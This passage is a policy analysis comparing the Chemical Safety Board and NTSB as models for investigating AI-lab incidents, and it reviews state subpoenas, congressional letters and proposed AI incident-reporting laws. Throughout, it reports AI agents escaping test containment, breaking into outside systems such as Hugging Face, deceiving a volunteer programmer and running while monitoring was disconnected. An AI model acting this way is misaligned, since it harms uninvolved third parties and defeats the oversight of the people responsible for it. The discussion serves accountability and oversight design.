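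The investigators also found that a contractor had warned the mill about the tank. In July 2025 the contractor measured the tank's steel wall and found large areas below the minimum safe thickness. Its report described the tank as "[n]ot fit for continued service" without repairs and recommended an internal inspection. Nippon Dynawave had the outside of the tank measured again in October 2025 and February 2026, with similar results. It did not inspect the inside, repair the wall, lower the permitted liquid level or take the tank out of use.

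The board did not present the warning as the cause. When the Chemical Safety Board (2026) announced the update on 28 August, supervisory investigator Mark Wingard said his team was examining why the tank had stayed in service. The team was also looking at how the company managed large repair projects and prepared for emergencies, and whether the rules and industry guidance for paper mills were adequate. The workers' union, quoted by Packaging Dive (2026), also declined for now to draw conclusions about responsibility. But a law firm for one victim's family cited the finding the same day, although Congress bars the use of the board's conclusions in suits for damages.

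The physical evidence takes longer to examine. The mill's contractors have been taking the tank apart since early August, logging and preserving each piece under procedures that government investigators reviewed. The company expects this work to finish in December and laboratory tests of the metal to follow in early 2027, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026). The board plans to publish its final report in spring 2027, which is a tight schedule because the company doubts that anyone will establish the root cause before late spring or summer.

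### What a regulator found at the same mill

Washington State's workplace regulator, the Department of Labor & Industries, finished its investigation before the CSB. On 20 November it announced that it had found 75 safety violations and fined Nippon Dynawave $9.18 million, the largest such penalty in the department's history (*Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties*, 2026). In six months its staff had interviewed more than 70 witnesses, reviewed more than 40,000 documents, and obtained emails showing that managers knew about the thin walls and discussed their options. The department counted one violation for each of the 43 weeks the tank stayed in use without changes after the first report.

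So the regulator had the same warning, the same tank and considerable evidence about what managers knew. It also offered a physical explanation, that the pressure of the liquid exceeded the strength of the thinning wall. This gives some support to the view that a separate board repeats the work of regulators.

But the two inquiries use that evidence to answer different questions. To prove a violation, the department had to show that the wall was too thin, that the company knew, and that it did nothing. Nippon Dynawave argues that investigators can establish all of this before specialists have explained the failure. The argument suits the company, but it is correct. The department also has a six-month legal deadline, and the laboratory tests have not begun. A regulator is poorly placed to judge whether its own rules for paper mills were good enough, which is one of the questions the board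 has left open.

Witnesses still face legal risk even when the inquiries are separate. OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026) reported that the state attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation. The department will also refer its citations for possible prosecution. An employee who talks to the board therefore knows that prosecutors are examining the same decisions. That conversation is probably easier because the board cannot punish anyone, but the board cannot promise that nobody else will punish the employee.

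### Few people and late reports

The board does this work with a small budget and staff. It had $14 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and fewer than 50 employees, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The fine on Nippon Dynawave equals about two-thirds of that budget.

By law, the board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. Since Catherine Sandoval resigned in July 2025, it has had only two, Sylvia Johnson and the chair, Steve Owens, so it lacks a quorum. It also lacked one for about a year before Sandoval arrived in February 2023. Both remaining terms end in February 2027, shortly before the Longview report is due, so the board could have no members by then unless the Senate confirms new ones.

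Despite the shortage, the board published a report on 10 August 2026 on the explosion that killed two workers at U.S. Steel's Clairton plant in Pennsylvania on 11 August 2025. *Pennsylvania coke plant explosion 'should never have happened'* (Borst, 2026) reports that the investigators blamed an informal cleaning procedure, the placement of buildings and a weak safety management system. A year is quick for the board. Its report on the May 2017 Didion Milling explosion in Wisconsin, which killed five workers, came out in December 2023, as the board worked through a backlog of overdue cases.

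A lack of money explains only part of such delays. The board's independence protected its findings from the agencies it might criticise, but did not ensure that it was well run. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general, who also audits the board, concluded that the board lacked an effective system for managing its investigations and needed to finish them sooner. In 2015 the same office reported that Rafael Moure-Eraso, the chair who had won the Transocean case, had used private email accounts for official business. He resigned that March.

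The board's influence is harder to measure than its speed. The board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations since 1998. It closes a recommendation when the recipient carries it out, but it may also close one that the recipient has refused, so the number of closed recommendations does not show how many led to changes.

### The case for abolishing it

President Trump's White House asked Congress to eliminate the Chemical Safety Board in five budget requests between 2017 and 2025, and has since asked a sixth time. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* contains little more than a short history and a request for $0, as part of plans to "streamline functions across government".

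The fiscal 2026 request had given a fuller argument. According to Joselow's *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency*, it described the board's work as duplicating "substantial capabilities" of the EPA and OSHA. It also criticised the board for producing unrequested studies and recommending policies it had no power to create or enforce. It concluded that agencies that can issue regulations should do this work instead.

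This argument appeared under the board's own name, but Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, thought the White House had imposed it. If he is right, the law against making the board clear its budget requests with other officials did not protect it. The White House budget office did not respond to Joselow's questions.

The claim of duplication is partly true, as Longview shows, but describing the board's lack of enforcement power as a defect overlooks that Congress withheld that power deliberately. In Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog*, Barab says the board can examine matters OSHA cannot, such as workers' exhaustion and training. The board also looks at changes of management and cuts to safety budgets. Moving this work into the EPA or OSHA would give it to people who can regulate, but they would also be investigating the effects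 of their own rules.

The industry that the board investigates wants to keep it. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade group for chemical companies, told Joselow that it valued the board's work and would lobby for it. The Chlorine Institute called for full funding or "a comparable alternative". Edward Speyer, a chemical engineer, told Chemical Processing that companies mostly keep their accidents to themselves, so he learns about hazards he has not met at his own plant from the board's reports. Companies surely find the board easier to support because it cannot fine them. Still, their support suggests that AI labs might come to value an investigator that told them what had gone wrong at a competitor.

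Members of Congress have objected too. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, warned that closing the board would mean more chemical disasters. Both chambers rejected the fiscal 2026 request, 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, although those votes were on a package that also funded much larger agencies. The House had first proposed $8.2 million for the board, and the Senate $14.4 million.

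The same argument is under way for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Congress had not agreed on full-year budgets by then, so it passed a stopgap law that funds federal agencies until 11 December, as Bergeson & Campbell's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) explains. Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's rate of spending, which for the board is about $14 million a year.

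The House's plan for the full year would give the board much less. On 3 June, eight days after the Longview tank burst, the House Appropriations Committee voted 35 to 27 to approve the bill that funds the board (*Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give the board $8 million, a cut of more than 40%, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its bills on 16 November, which left the two chambers less than four weeks to settle the difference or pass another stopgap.

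## How does the US transportation safety board investigate pipeline accidents?

Congress modelled the CSB on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is older and much larger, with about 400 employees. The NTSB covers every form of transport, including pipelines, because they carry gas and oil. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974. *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006) explains that the separation let the NTSB judge the department's rules from outside.

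Under what is called the party system, NTSB investigators do much of their fact-finding alongside engineers from the company whose pipeline failed. This gives the board expertise it could not afford to employ.

### The mandate and the powers

Section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the board to investigate any pipeline accident that involves a death, substantial property damage or significant injury to the environment. The board may also investigate other transport accidents that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. Because the pipeline test depends on the harm, a company has less room for arguments like Transocean's over whether a floating rig was "stationary".

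The board's investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies. These agencies may take part, but Congress barred them from helping to determine the probable cause, which is the board's formal finding on why the accident happened. If the event turns out to be a crime, the board loses its priority and the FBI or local police take the lead.

The board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. If someone refuses to comply, the board, like the CSB, has to sue in a federal district court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt under section 1113 of the U.S. Code. Investigators can enter the accident site and inspect any related record or facility. They can also test pipeline parts. Only the board may decide which tests to run, who runs them and who watches, so a company can't decide for itself how to test the broken pipe.

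In 2024 Congress gave the board the power to demand data, now in section 1134 of the U.S. Code. The board can require operators and manufacturers to hand over recorded information, whatever it needs to interpret the recordings, and enough design data to run its own simulation of the accident. This power, which the outside researchers at OpenAI did not have, also covers suppliers and parent companies.

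### How the board differs from the pipeline regulator

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the federal safety rules for pipelines and can fine companies that break them. State agencies inspect most lines that stay within one state, under agreements with PHMSA. PHMSA's inspectors check whether a company is complying with the rules, and *49 US Code 60117* allows courts to use their accident reports in lawsuits, but Congress barred using NTSB reports in suits for damages.

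The two kinds of inquiry into the same accident can run for years. On 24 March 2023, leaking gas exploded in a chocolate factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killing seven workers. The NTSB met to decide the probable cause in December 2024, according to Materials Performance's *NTSB* (2025), and published its full report the following March. A year later, the state regulator's enforcement staff filed a complaint seeking a $2.57 million penalty from the gas company, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Deadly West Reading Chocolate Factory Explosion Prompts PUC Safety Complaint Against UGI* (2026). The NTSB had made recommendations to both the regulator and the company.

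### From the launch to the vote

An investigation starts when the board learns of an accident and the managers responsible for that form of transport decide to send a team. The team sets up a command post nearby, usually in a hotel, and holds an organisational meeting. At the meeting, the investigator-in-charge names the parties, which are the outside organisations that will help gather facts. In a pipeline case, the parties typically include the operator and the regulators.

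The board chooses the parties and admits only organisations with expertise it needs. Each company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, accepting the board's direction and acknowledging that neither they nor their employer may withhold relevant information. Lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants cannot take part. The company also appoints a coordinator senior enough to answer requests without seeking approval.

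The representatives join working groups, each run by an NTSB investigator and covering one subject. They must tell the head of their group whatever they learn, and they need permission to share it with colleagues outside the investigation. They may not comment publicly on possible causes until the board has adopted its report. When the on-site work ends, every member signs the group's field notes. Members who disagree with a passage still sign, but write their objection beside it.

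The head of each group then turns the notes into a factual report. Group members check a draft but cannot veto the final text. The board places the factual reports in a public docket, so outsiders can check the evidence behind its conclusions. Confidentiality rules keep some material out of the docket.

Company staff have no part in the analysis, and NTSB staff write the draft report. Each party may submit its own view of the cause and proposed recommendations, which also go into the docket. In larger cases, the board members debate and vote on the draft at a public meeting. Parties may not interact with the board members at that meeting, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. Senior staff can approve other reports without a meeting.

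The final report sets out the probable cause and the recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt each recommendation addressed to it, half the time the EPA and the Labor Department get to answer the CSB. The Secretary must give reasons for any refusal. The board can issue urgent recommendations before the final report, as soon as it finds a danger.

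### What is wrong with the party system

The board relies on companies partly because it investigates well over a thousand accidents and incidents a year, mostly in aviation. A pipeline company also knows things no outsider does, such as how it laid a particular pipe or what an alarm in its control room means. And its engineers can start fixing a fault as soon as the investigation finds it.

By the late 1990s, critics were attacking the board for relying on potential defendants for information. Its chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) studied aviation, where more money was at stake in lawsuits than before and the board's findings had become more important to those cases. They concluded that relying on these parties worked well in most circumstances "despite inherent conflicts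 of interest". They urged the board to make more use of experts from universities and government laboratories, and to train its own staff better so that they could lead the companies' specialists.

One defence of the system, reported by Salon (1999), is that every party has a conflict of interest, so the biases balance out. This is plausible for a plane crash, where the airline and the manufacturer each have the knowledge and the motive to correct the other. It is less plausible for a pipeline that one company built, ran and inspected. AI incidents could be of either kind. Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account against its own records, but a victim that noticed nothing, like two of those Claude broke into, has little evidence with which to challenge a lab.

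Parties can put pressure on the board even when their interests conflict. American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001 after its tail fin broke off. The board's former chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, said that the airline and Airbus, which had made the plane, both put intense pressure on board members over the wording of the report. She maintained that lobbying had delayed investigations without changing their outcome. But Elias points out that the board, with two members dissenting, changed the order of causes its staff had recommended, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training.

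The change was defensible because the new order more closely matched the final report's recommendations. Elias's account doesn't show that lobbying caused it, but nobody outside the board could rule that out. That doubt matters because an investigator whose findings have no legal force needs people to believe them.

The same review found that the board had followed only part of RAND's advice. The board had signed an agreement with NASA and worked closely with military laboratories, but outside scientists still mostly played supporting roles. Its guidance for parties excludes outside consultants from the working groups except in extremely rare circumstances, because the board invites parties for their knowledge of their own products.

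The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* offers a better defence of the system, which is that companies have less reason to hide things from the board because its reports cannot be used in damages suits. This protection is limited, because litigants can later use the underlying facts. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2017) advised pipeline operators to make sure the board's facts were accurate and complete: "This is the record you will be dealing with in all other matters." Companies therefore have strong reason to send good engineers, and some reason to choose engineers who are careful about what they say.

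### San Bruno: the records described a different pipe

On 9 September 2010 a 30-inch gas pipeline exploded beneath a neighbourhood in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

PG&E's records described that stretch of the line as seamless pipe, but the piece that investigators recovered had a seam running along it. In the laboratory, they found that the section consisted of several short lengths of pipe and that some of the seams were welded only partway through the metal. The faulty section had been in the ground since 1956. PG&E had relied on its records to decide which dangers to look for, so it had never looked for a bad seam there.

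In January 2011, months before it determined the cause, the board issued urgent recommendations telling PG&E to search for reliable records of its other lines and to calculate safe pressures from them. It adopted the final report on 30 August 2011, just under a year after the explosion. The board concluded that the probable cause was PG&E's poor quality control in 1956 and its failure to find the defect in the decades since.

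The board also blamed regulators. California's utilities commission had failed to notice that PG&E's inspection programme was inadequate, and state and federal regulators had exempted older pipelines from pressure tests that might have exposed the weld.

The state commission penalised PG&E $1.6 billion in 2015. The main federal response came in 2019, when PHMSA required operators of many older gas lines that lacked adequate records to re-establish what pressure the pipes could safely take.

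San Bruno also shows that a party can obstruct an investigation despite the rule against withholding evidence. PG&E gave the board a document describing how it chose which pipes to inspect, then tried to withdraw it, saying it was an unapproved draft. Federal prosecutors argued that the company had been following that policy. In 2016, five years after the board's report, a jury convicted PG&E of obstructing the NTSB's investigation and of five violations of pipeline safety law.

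For an AI investigator, the broken pipe is the more useful part of the case. A review of the paperwork for Anthropic's tests might well have repeated the company's mistaken belief that the tests were offline, so someone had to check the actual connection.

### Marshall: 17 hours of alarms

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge split open near Marshall, Michigan. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, and much of it reached the Kalamazoo River. The spill killed nobody, but the board had to investigate because of the damage to property and the environment. By the time of the board's report, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

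Alarms sounded in Enbridge's control room in Edmonton almost immediately. The line was shutting down for planned work, and staff attributed the low pressure to a gap in the column of oil, which can form when a line stops. They restarted the pumps twice to fill the supposed gap, and about four-fifths of the spilled oil escaped during those two attempts. More than 17 hours after the rupture, a worker from a local gas company called to report oil on the ground.

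Investigators found from the pipe that it had ruptured because cracks had grown from corrosion beneath a loose protective coating. An inspection tool had detected defects there in 2005, but Enbridge did not repair them. The control-room records and interviews explained the 17-hour delay. Enbridge required staff to shut a line down if they could not resolve this kind of alarm within ten minutes, but the board found that they had got used to working around the rule. Investigators could then ask about training, supervision and shift handovers, instead of stopping at the person who misread the alarm.

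The same questions apply to OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let its hacking test continue after an alert.

The board took just under two years to investigate the Marshall spill. In its July 2012 report, it blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge and criticised PHMSA's weak rules on repairing cracks. PHMSA fined Enbridge $3.7 million, and the company later replaced the pipeline.

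### Merrimack Valley: advice within two months

On 13 September 2018, gas flowed at far too high a pressure into homes in three towns in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

Columbia Gas, the local utility, had been replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Sensors on the old main controlled the valves that fed gas into the system, and nobody had moved them to the new main. When workers disconnected the old main, the sensors registered falling pressure there, and the valves opened to let in more gas. The crew had followed Columbia Gas's plan. Investigators could establish the mechanism quickly from the work plans, the pipe layout and the pressure data.

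On 14 November, two months after the explosions and with its investigation still under way, the board issued urgent recommendations to NiSource, the owner of Columbia Gas, on engineering reviews, records and the control of gas pressure during such work. It also asked Massachusetts to end an exemption that let utilities carry out gas projects without a licensed engineer's approval. The state changed its law before the end of the year. In its final report, in September 2019, the board attributed the accident to weak engineering management in a system without adequate backup against excess pressure. Columbia Gas later pleaded guilty to breaking pipeline safety law, paid a $53 million fine and left the state.

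The NTSB can make early recommendations and still carry out a full investigation, because it keeps its access to the evidence after making them. METR had to choose between quick findings and a full investigation.

### Jackson: leaks that Atmos knew about

In the most recent of the four cases, Atmos Energy, a gas distributor with more than three million customers, detected two leaks in Jackson, Mississippi, and classed them as nonhazardous. Weeks later, on 24 January 2024, gas from one of the leaks exploded in a house, killing one person and injuring another. Three days after that, gas from the other leak exploded in a house less than a mile away, and the fire also destroyed a neighbouring home.

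The NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Home Explosions and Fires* (2026) reports that investigators found scratches on the first pipe where it had slid out of its coupling, a joint that was not designed to hold it in place. Clay soil that swells and shrinks with the weather had pulled the pipes loose over time. Tests found explosive levels of gas in the ground around both houses, and pressure records ruled out excess pressure like that in the Merrimack Valley.

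After examining the two leaks, the investigators looked at how Atmos graded all of its leaks. On the day of the first explosion, the company had 289 open leaks in and around Jackson, 228 of them in the category it considered least dangerous. When Atmos rechecked those 228, it found that 34 belonged in a higher category, including five that needed immediate repair. So about 15% of the lowest grades had either been wrong originally or gone out of date.

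The owner of the first house had smelled gas and called Atmos, which sent a technician three days after the original survey. The technician found no sign that gas was spreading but did not draw the required sketch of the readings, so the NTSB could not tell whether the leak had already begun to change.

Atmos began making changes before the NTSB released its final report on 12 March 2026, more than two years after the explosions. It shortened the deadline for repairing lower-grade leaks to six months and said it had repaired 2,206 leaks in the city by April 2025. The NTSB still wanted weekly checks on leaks in bad soil. Atmos already required these checks in Kansas for its middle category of leaks, but not in Mississippi.

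### When a recommendation counts as done

The board's main weakness is that it can only recommend changes. Elias reported in 2006 that about 83% of its more than 12,000 recommendations had led to acceptable improvements. That rate is high for an agency that cannot order changes, but it depends on the board's own judgement of what is acceptable, and the history of Atmos shows how that judgement can be wrong.

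After an explosion in Dallas killed one person in 2018, the board recommended that Atmos improve how it assessed risks across its network. The board closed the recommendation as acceptably completed in 2023 because Atmos reported several improvements, including alerts for places where the weather might make soil shift. In January 2024, shifting soil led to the two explosions in Jackson. Atmos introduced a soil-alert system for its Mississippi division only after the explosions, and the board again found its risk programme inadequate.

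The board had relied on Atmos to describe its own progress, but the board's latest report asks the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit PHMSA's current assessment of the company. The audit would include whether Atmos applies what it learns in one state to the others. A related recommendation to PHMSA, also from the Dallas case, has been open since 2021.

### Time, staff and money

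The NTSB usually aims to publish a report within 12 to 24 months (*The Investigative Process*). Smaller cases do not necessarily go faster. An investigation in Kansas took almost 19 months, although the explosion hurt nobody and did $875,000 of damage (Jacobs, 2026, *NTSB releases final report on Hutchinson gas leak, building explosion*). Investigators traced the explosion to a weak weld from 1936 but could not identify what force broke the weld or how the gas got into the building. A pipeline may stay in use for decades, so a late finding about it is still useful. An AI lab may have replaced the model by the time a report comes out, although it could still be running its tests in much the same way.

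The board had 396 employees in 2006 and about 400 in March 2025. In 2006 it asked for 475 because it could not send investigators to enough crashes. Congress gave it $140 million for fiscal 2024, roughly ten times the CSB's budget. The companies under investigation can spend far more than either agency.

The board has five seats. The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can come from one party, and at least three must be chosen for technical or safety expertise. Members whose terms expire can stay until a successor arrives, which protects the NTSB from suddenly being left without members, a risk the CSB now faces. Members can still be dismissed, and in May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Democrat who had been the board's vice chair, before his term ended.

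## Who can investigate an AI lab today, and what should open a case?

Congress told the NTSB which pipeline accidents to investigate and gave it the powers to do so. No US law does the same for AI. After July 2026, officials who wanted answers from OpenAI had to use powers meant for consumer protection, congressional oversight and criminal enforcement. Some states and the European Union also require labs to report certain incidents, and members of Congress have proposed federal versions. These rules mostly rely on labs to report their own incidents, so they do little about an incident that a lab denies.

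### What officials demanded from OpenAI

The states made the firmest demands. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve 11 kinds of material, including records of the attack and staff complaints about testing safeguards. The attorneys general warned that if the matter went to court, OpenAI could face penalties for failing to keep evidence. They also asked it to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it ran them safely.

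The Alabama Attorney General then issued the *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, which gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer 16 requests. OpenAI had to name every employee who was involved in the attack or the testing behind it, or who had raised a concern about the safety of testing. It also had to hand over all documents about other break-ins by its agents. If a relevant document no longer existed, the company had to say who had destroyed it, when and why. Someone at OpenAI also had to swear that nobody had concealed or altered anything, a guarantee with no equivalent for METR and Redwood.

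A safety investigator could use most of these terms unchanged, but the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced the subpoena as part of a narrower inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The subpoena does not commit the office to publishing what it learns about causes. A larger coalition of attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) shows that this probe covers a wide range of topics and was under way by mid-June, before the attack.

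Members of Congress sent letters, which OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, asked for the logs and called for hearings and a full investigation. OpenAI replied on 31 August without sending any logs. It pointed to a conference talk, its own report, the METR and Redwood report, and reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

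Two days later Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, saying OpenAI had not disclosed how often its models had reached the internet without permission and had not responded to press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Casar said the company also had not explained what happened to the credentials and data the agents took, and had not named any law enforcement or other government agency with which it had shared information. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

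Two senators then asked about management, which METR's agreement had left out. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, asked when the safety committee that advises OpenAI's board had learned of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. He also asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment, and set a deadline of 24 September. Hawley asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, all due on 1 October. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report. By early December, no reply to Hawley or further step in his investigation appears to have become public.

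Casar and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party in their chambers, so neither could issue a subpoena alone. Hawley chairs a subcommittee, which gives him a more realistic chance of getting one. But his inquiry is broader than the incident. CyberScoop quotes him as planning to examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", which will not help much in finding out who restarted the hacking tests in July.

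Criminal investigators could also use search warrants to get evidence. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI, according to the attorneys general's letter. But criminal investigators usually keep their evidence confidential unless a case reaches court. If they decide that nobody intended the attack, the public may learn nothing about why it happened.

### What labs must report

Three reporting laws matter most here: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Members of Congress have proposed three federal duties, in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

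| Law or bill | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | To whom | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Incidents that cause or threaten grave harm to people, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can sue for penalties |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar incidents | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | The attorney general can sue for penalties |
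| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers that train models above a set amount of computing power | Stolen weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, some deception | 72 hours | The Commerce Department | The department can order an assessment by a private verifier |
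| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers the Commerce Department designates | Evasion of oversight, unauthorised access, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days | The Commerce Department | Subpoena, to check compliance with the reporting duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from very costly models | Loss of control, concealment or major harm, outside testing | 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security | Subpoena; inspection after an emergency order |

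The EU has the strongest powers of the three laws in the table. The AI Act requires a report without undue delay, and the code of practice, which labs sign voluntarily, sets the exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web considers that attack reportable under the Act, but notes that the office responsible is small.

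### What the federal bills would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July. Its most useful provision would require labs to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if it harmed nobody. But the bill does not define the phrase, so OpenAI could argue that its staff never lost control of the model, only of some agents in one test. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

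The bill would also let members of the public report incidents. But the new Commerce Department official in charge would only have to review developers' reports, and could ignore the rest. Reports of disputed incidents are likely to come from members of the public.

Under the bill, the government would rely on private "independent verification organizations" that it licenses. Each lab with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the lab's safety practices kept catastrophic risks acceptably low. The lab would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier would have to disclose any limits on what it saw. After an incident, the government could order an extra assessment, but the bill's reporting provisions do not include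 a subpoena.

METR would have been far better placed with those rights in August. But a verifier is a poor choice to investigate an incident at a lab it assesses. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. After an incident, it would have a strong interest in showing that it had given a warning or that the event did not matter much. Congress kept the CSB separate from the EPA and OSHA to avoid the same problem. The government could avoid it here by ordering the assessment from a different verifier, but that verifier would still be assessing whether the lab's practices were adequate, not what had caused the event.

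The bill would also stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on frontier labs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as targets. The bill would preserve general laws, so Alabama could probably still have issued its subpoena.

Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is a better fit for disputed incidents in one respect. It would let the Commerce Department subpoena evidence to determine whether a lab had failed to report an incident, even if the lab denied that one had occurred. But the bill does not direct the department to explain the causes once it has established that the lab should have reported.

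Moran's bill also covers near misses in which serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it. The CSB, by contrast, cannot issue subpoenas over a near miss alone, as the Exxon Mobil ruling confirmed. Under the bill, a lab's report could not be used as evidence against it in court, which should make labs more candid.

Both Moran's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act make exceptions for testing, which is where most of the 2026 incidents began. Moran's narrow exception applies only to behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and only if the model is not in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in public use. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking of practice targets, not of Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

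The proposed Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic record of its operation. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could say that this covers its agents because they were taking a structured test, and Hugging Face could reply that its servers were not part of any test. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have had this kind of case in mind.

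Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would let companies, researchers and civil society groups voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents to a federal standards agency, which would link reports of the same event. This would help investigators notice a pattern across several websites, but a lab could still choose not to report.

Progress in the House has been slow. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that Moran's bill went to the same committee in June. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). None of the three reporting bills appears to have become law since.

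In September, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, The Next Web reported. Such a notice requirement would cover much more than the state laws because it would not depend on how much damage followed. But OpenAI would still decide whether its agents had circumvented anything.

### Why a lab's own report is not enough

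The deadlines in the federal bills start when the lab knows of an incident, becomes aware of it or has reason to believe it happened. This works if the lab notices the event and agrees about what it was. In 2026 Anthropic took months to notice an incident, OpenAI left the German wiki out of its report, and Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

Fines only partly solve the problem of getting labs to report incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab could owe up to $1 million for each day it failed to report. To collect, the government would have to prove that a reportable incident had occurred, and much of the evidence would be in the lab's own transcripts. A lab that expected nobody to see them could deny the incident at little risk. An investigator must therefore be able to open a case without the lab's agreement and before anyone has proved that the incident happened.

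### Harm, loss of control, complaints and disclosures

The CSB and the NTSB mostly respond to harm, and deaths and repair bills are fairly easy to verify. But a harm threshold would have excluded the June takeover of OpenAI's package service, which harmed nobody outside the company. It would also trigger investigations of cases that belong with the police. For example, a criminal who used a public model to rob a bank could cause millions of dollars in damage without any failure of containment.

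Loss of control can come to light much earlier, when investigators might still prevent the damage. But agents that rarely give up will often try things they should not, and an investigator who opened a case for every blocked attempt would have no time for anything else. Labs and investigators would also argue about what "control" means. A more practical test is whether an agent got past a limit the lab had set, or acted on a person without that person's consent or on a system without its owner's consent. The second condition would cover AISI's agents, which had permission to use the internet but not to deceive a volunteer programmer.

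A victim can complain without the lab's involvement. Hugging Face published its findings before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the rules should not require a victim to name the lab. Victims can also be wrong about who attacked them, since a human hacker can pose as an AI agent and a customer can misuse a lab's model. Some victims never notice the attack, as happened with two of the organisations that Claude broke into. Outside researchers, such as the people who found the wiki edits, should therefore be able to complain too.

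Staff can disclose what no outsider could see, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Staff disclosures are valuable only if people can make them without losing their jobs. Sometimes they will come from people who know only part of the story, or whose real objection is to a management decision. An investigator can usually identify these by asking for a date, a system or a document.

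None of the four is good enough alone. Accepting all of them would catch most incidents but also bring in many false claims, so the first response has to require few resources.

### A rule in two stages

The solution is to set a low threshold for preserving evidence and a higher one for a full investigation.

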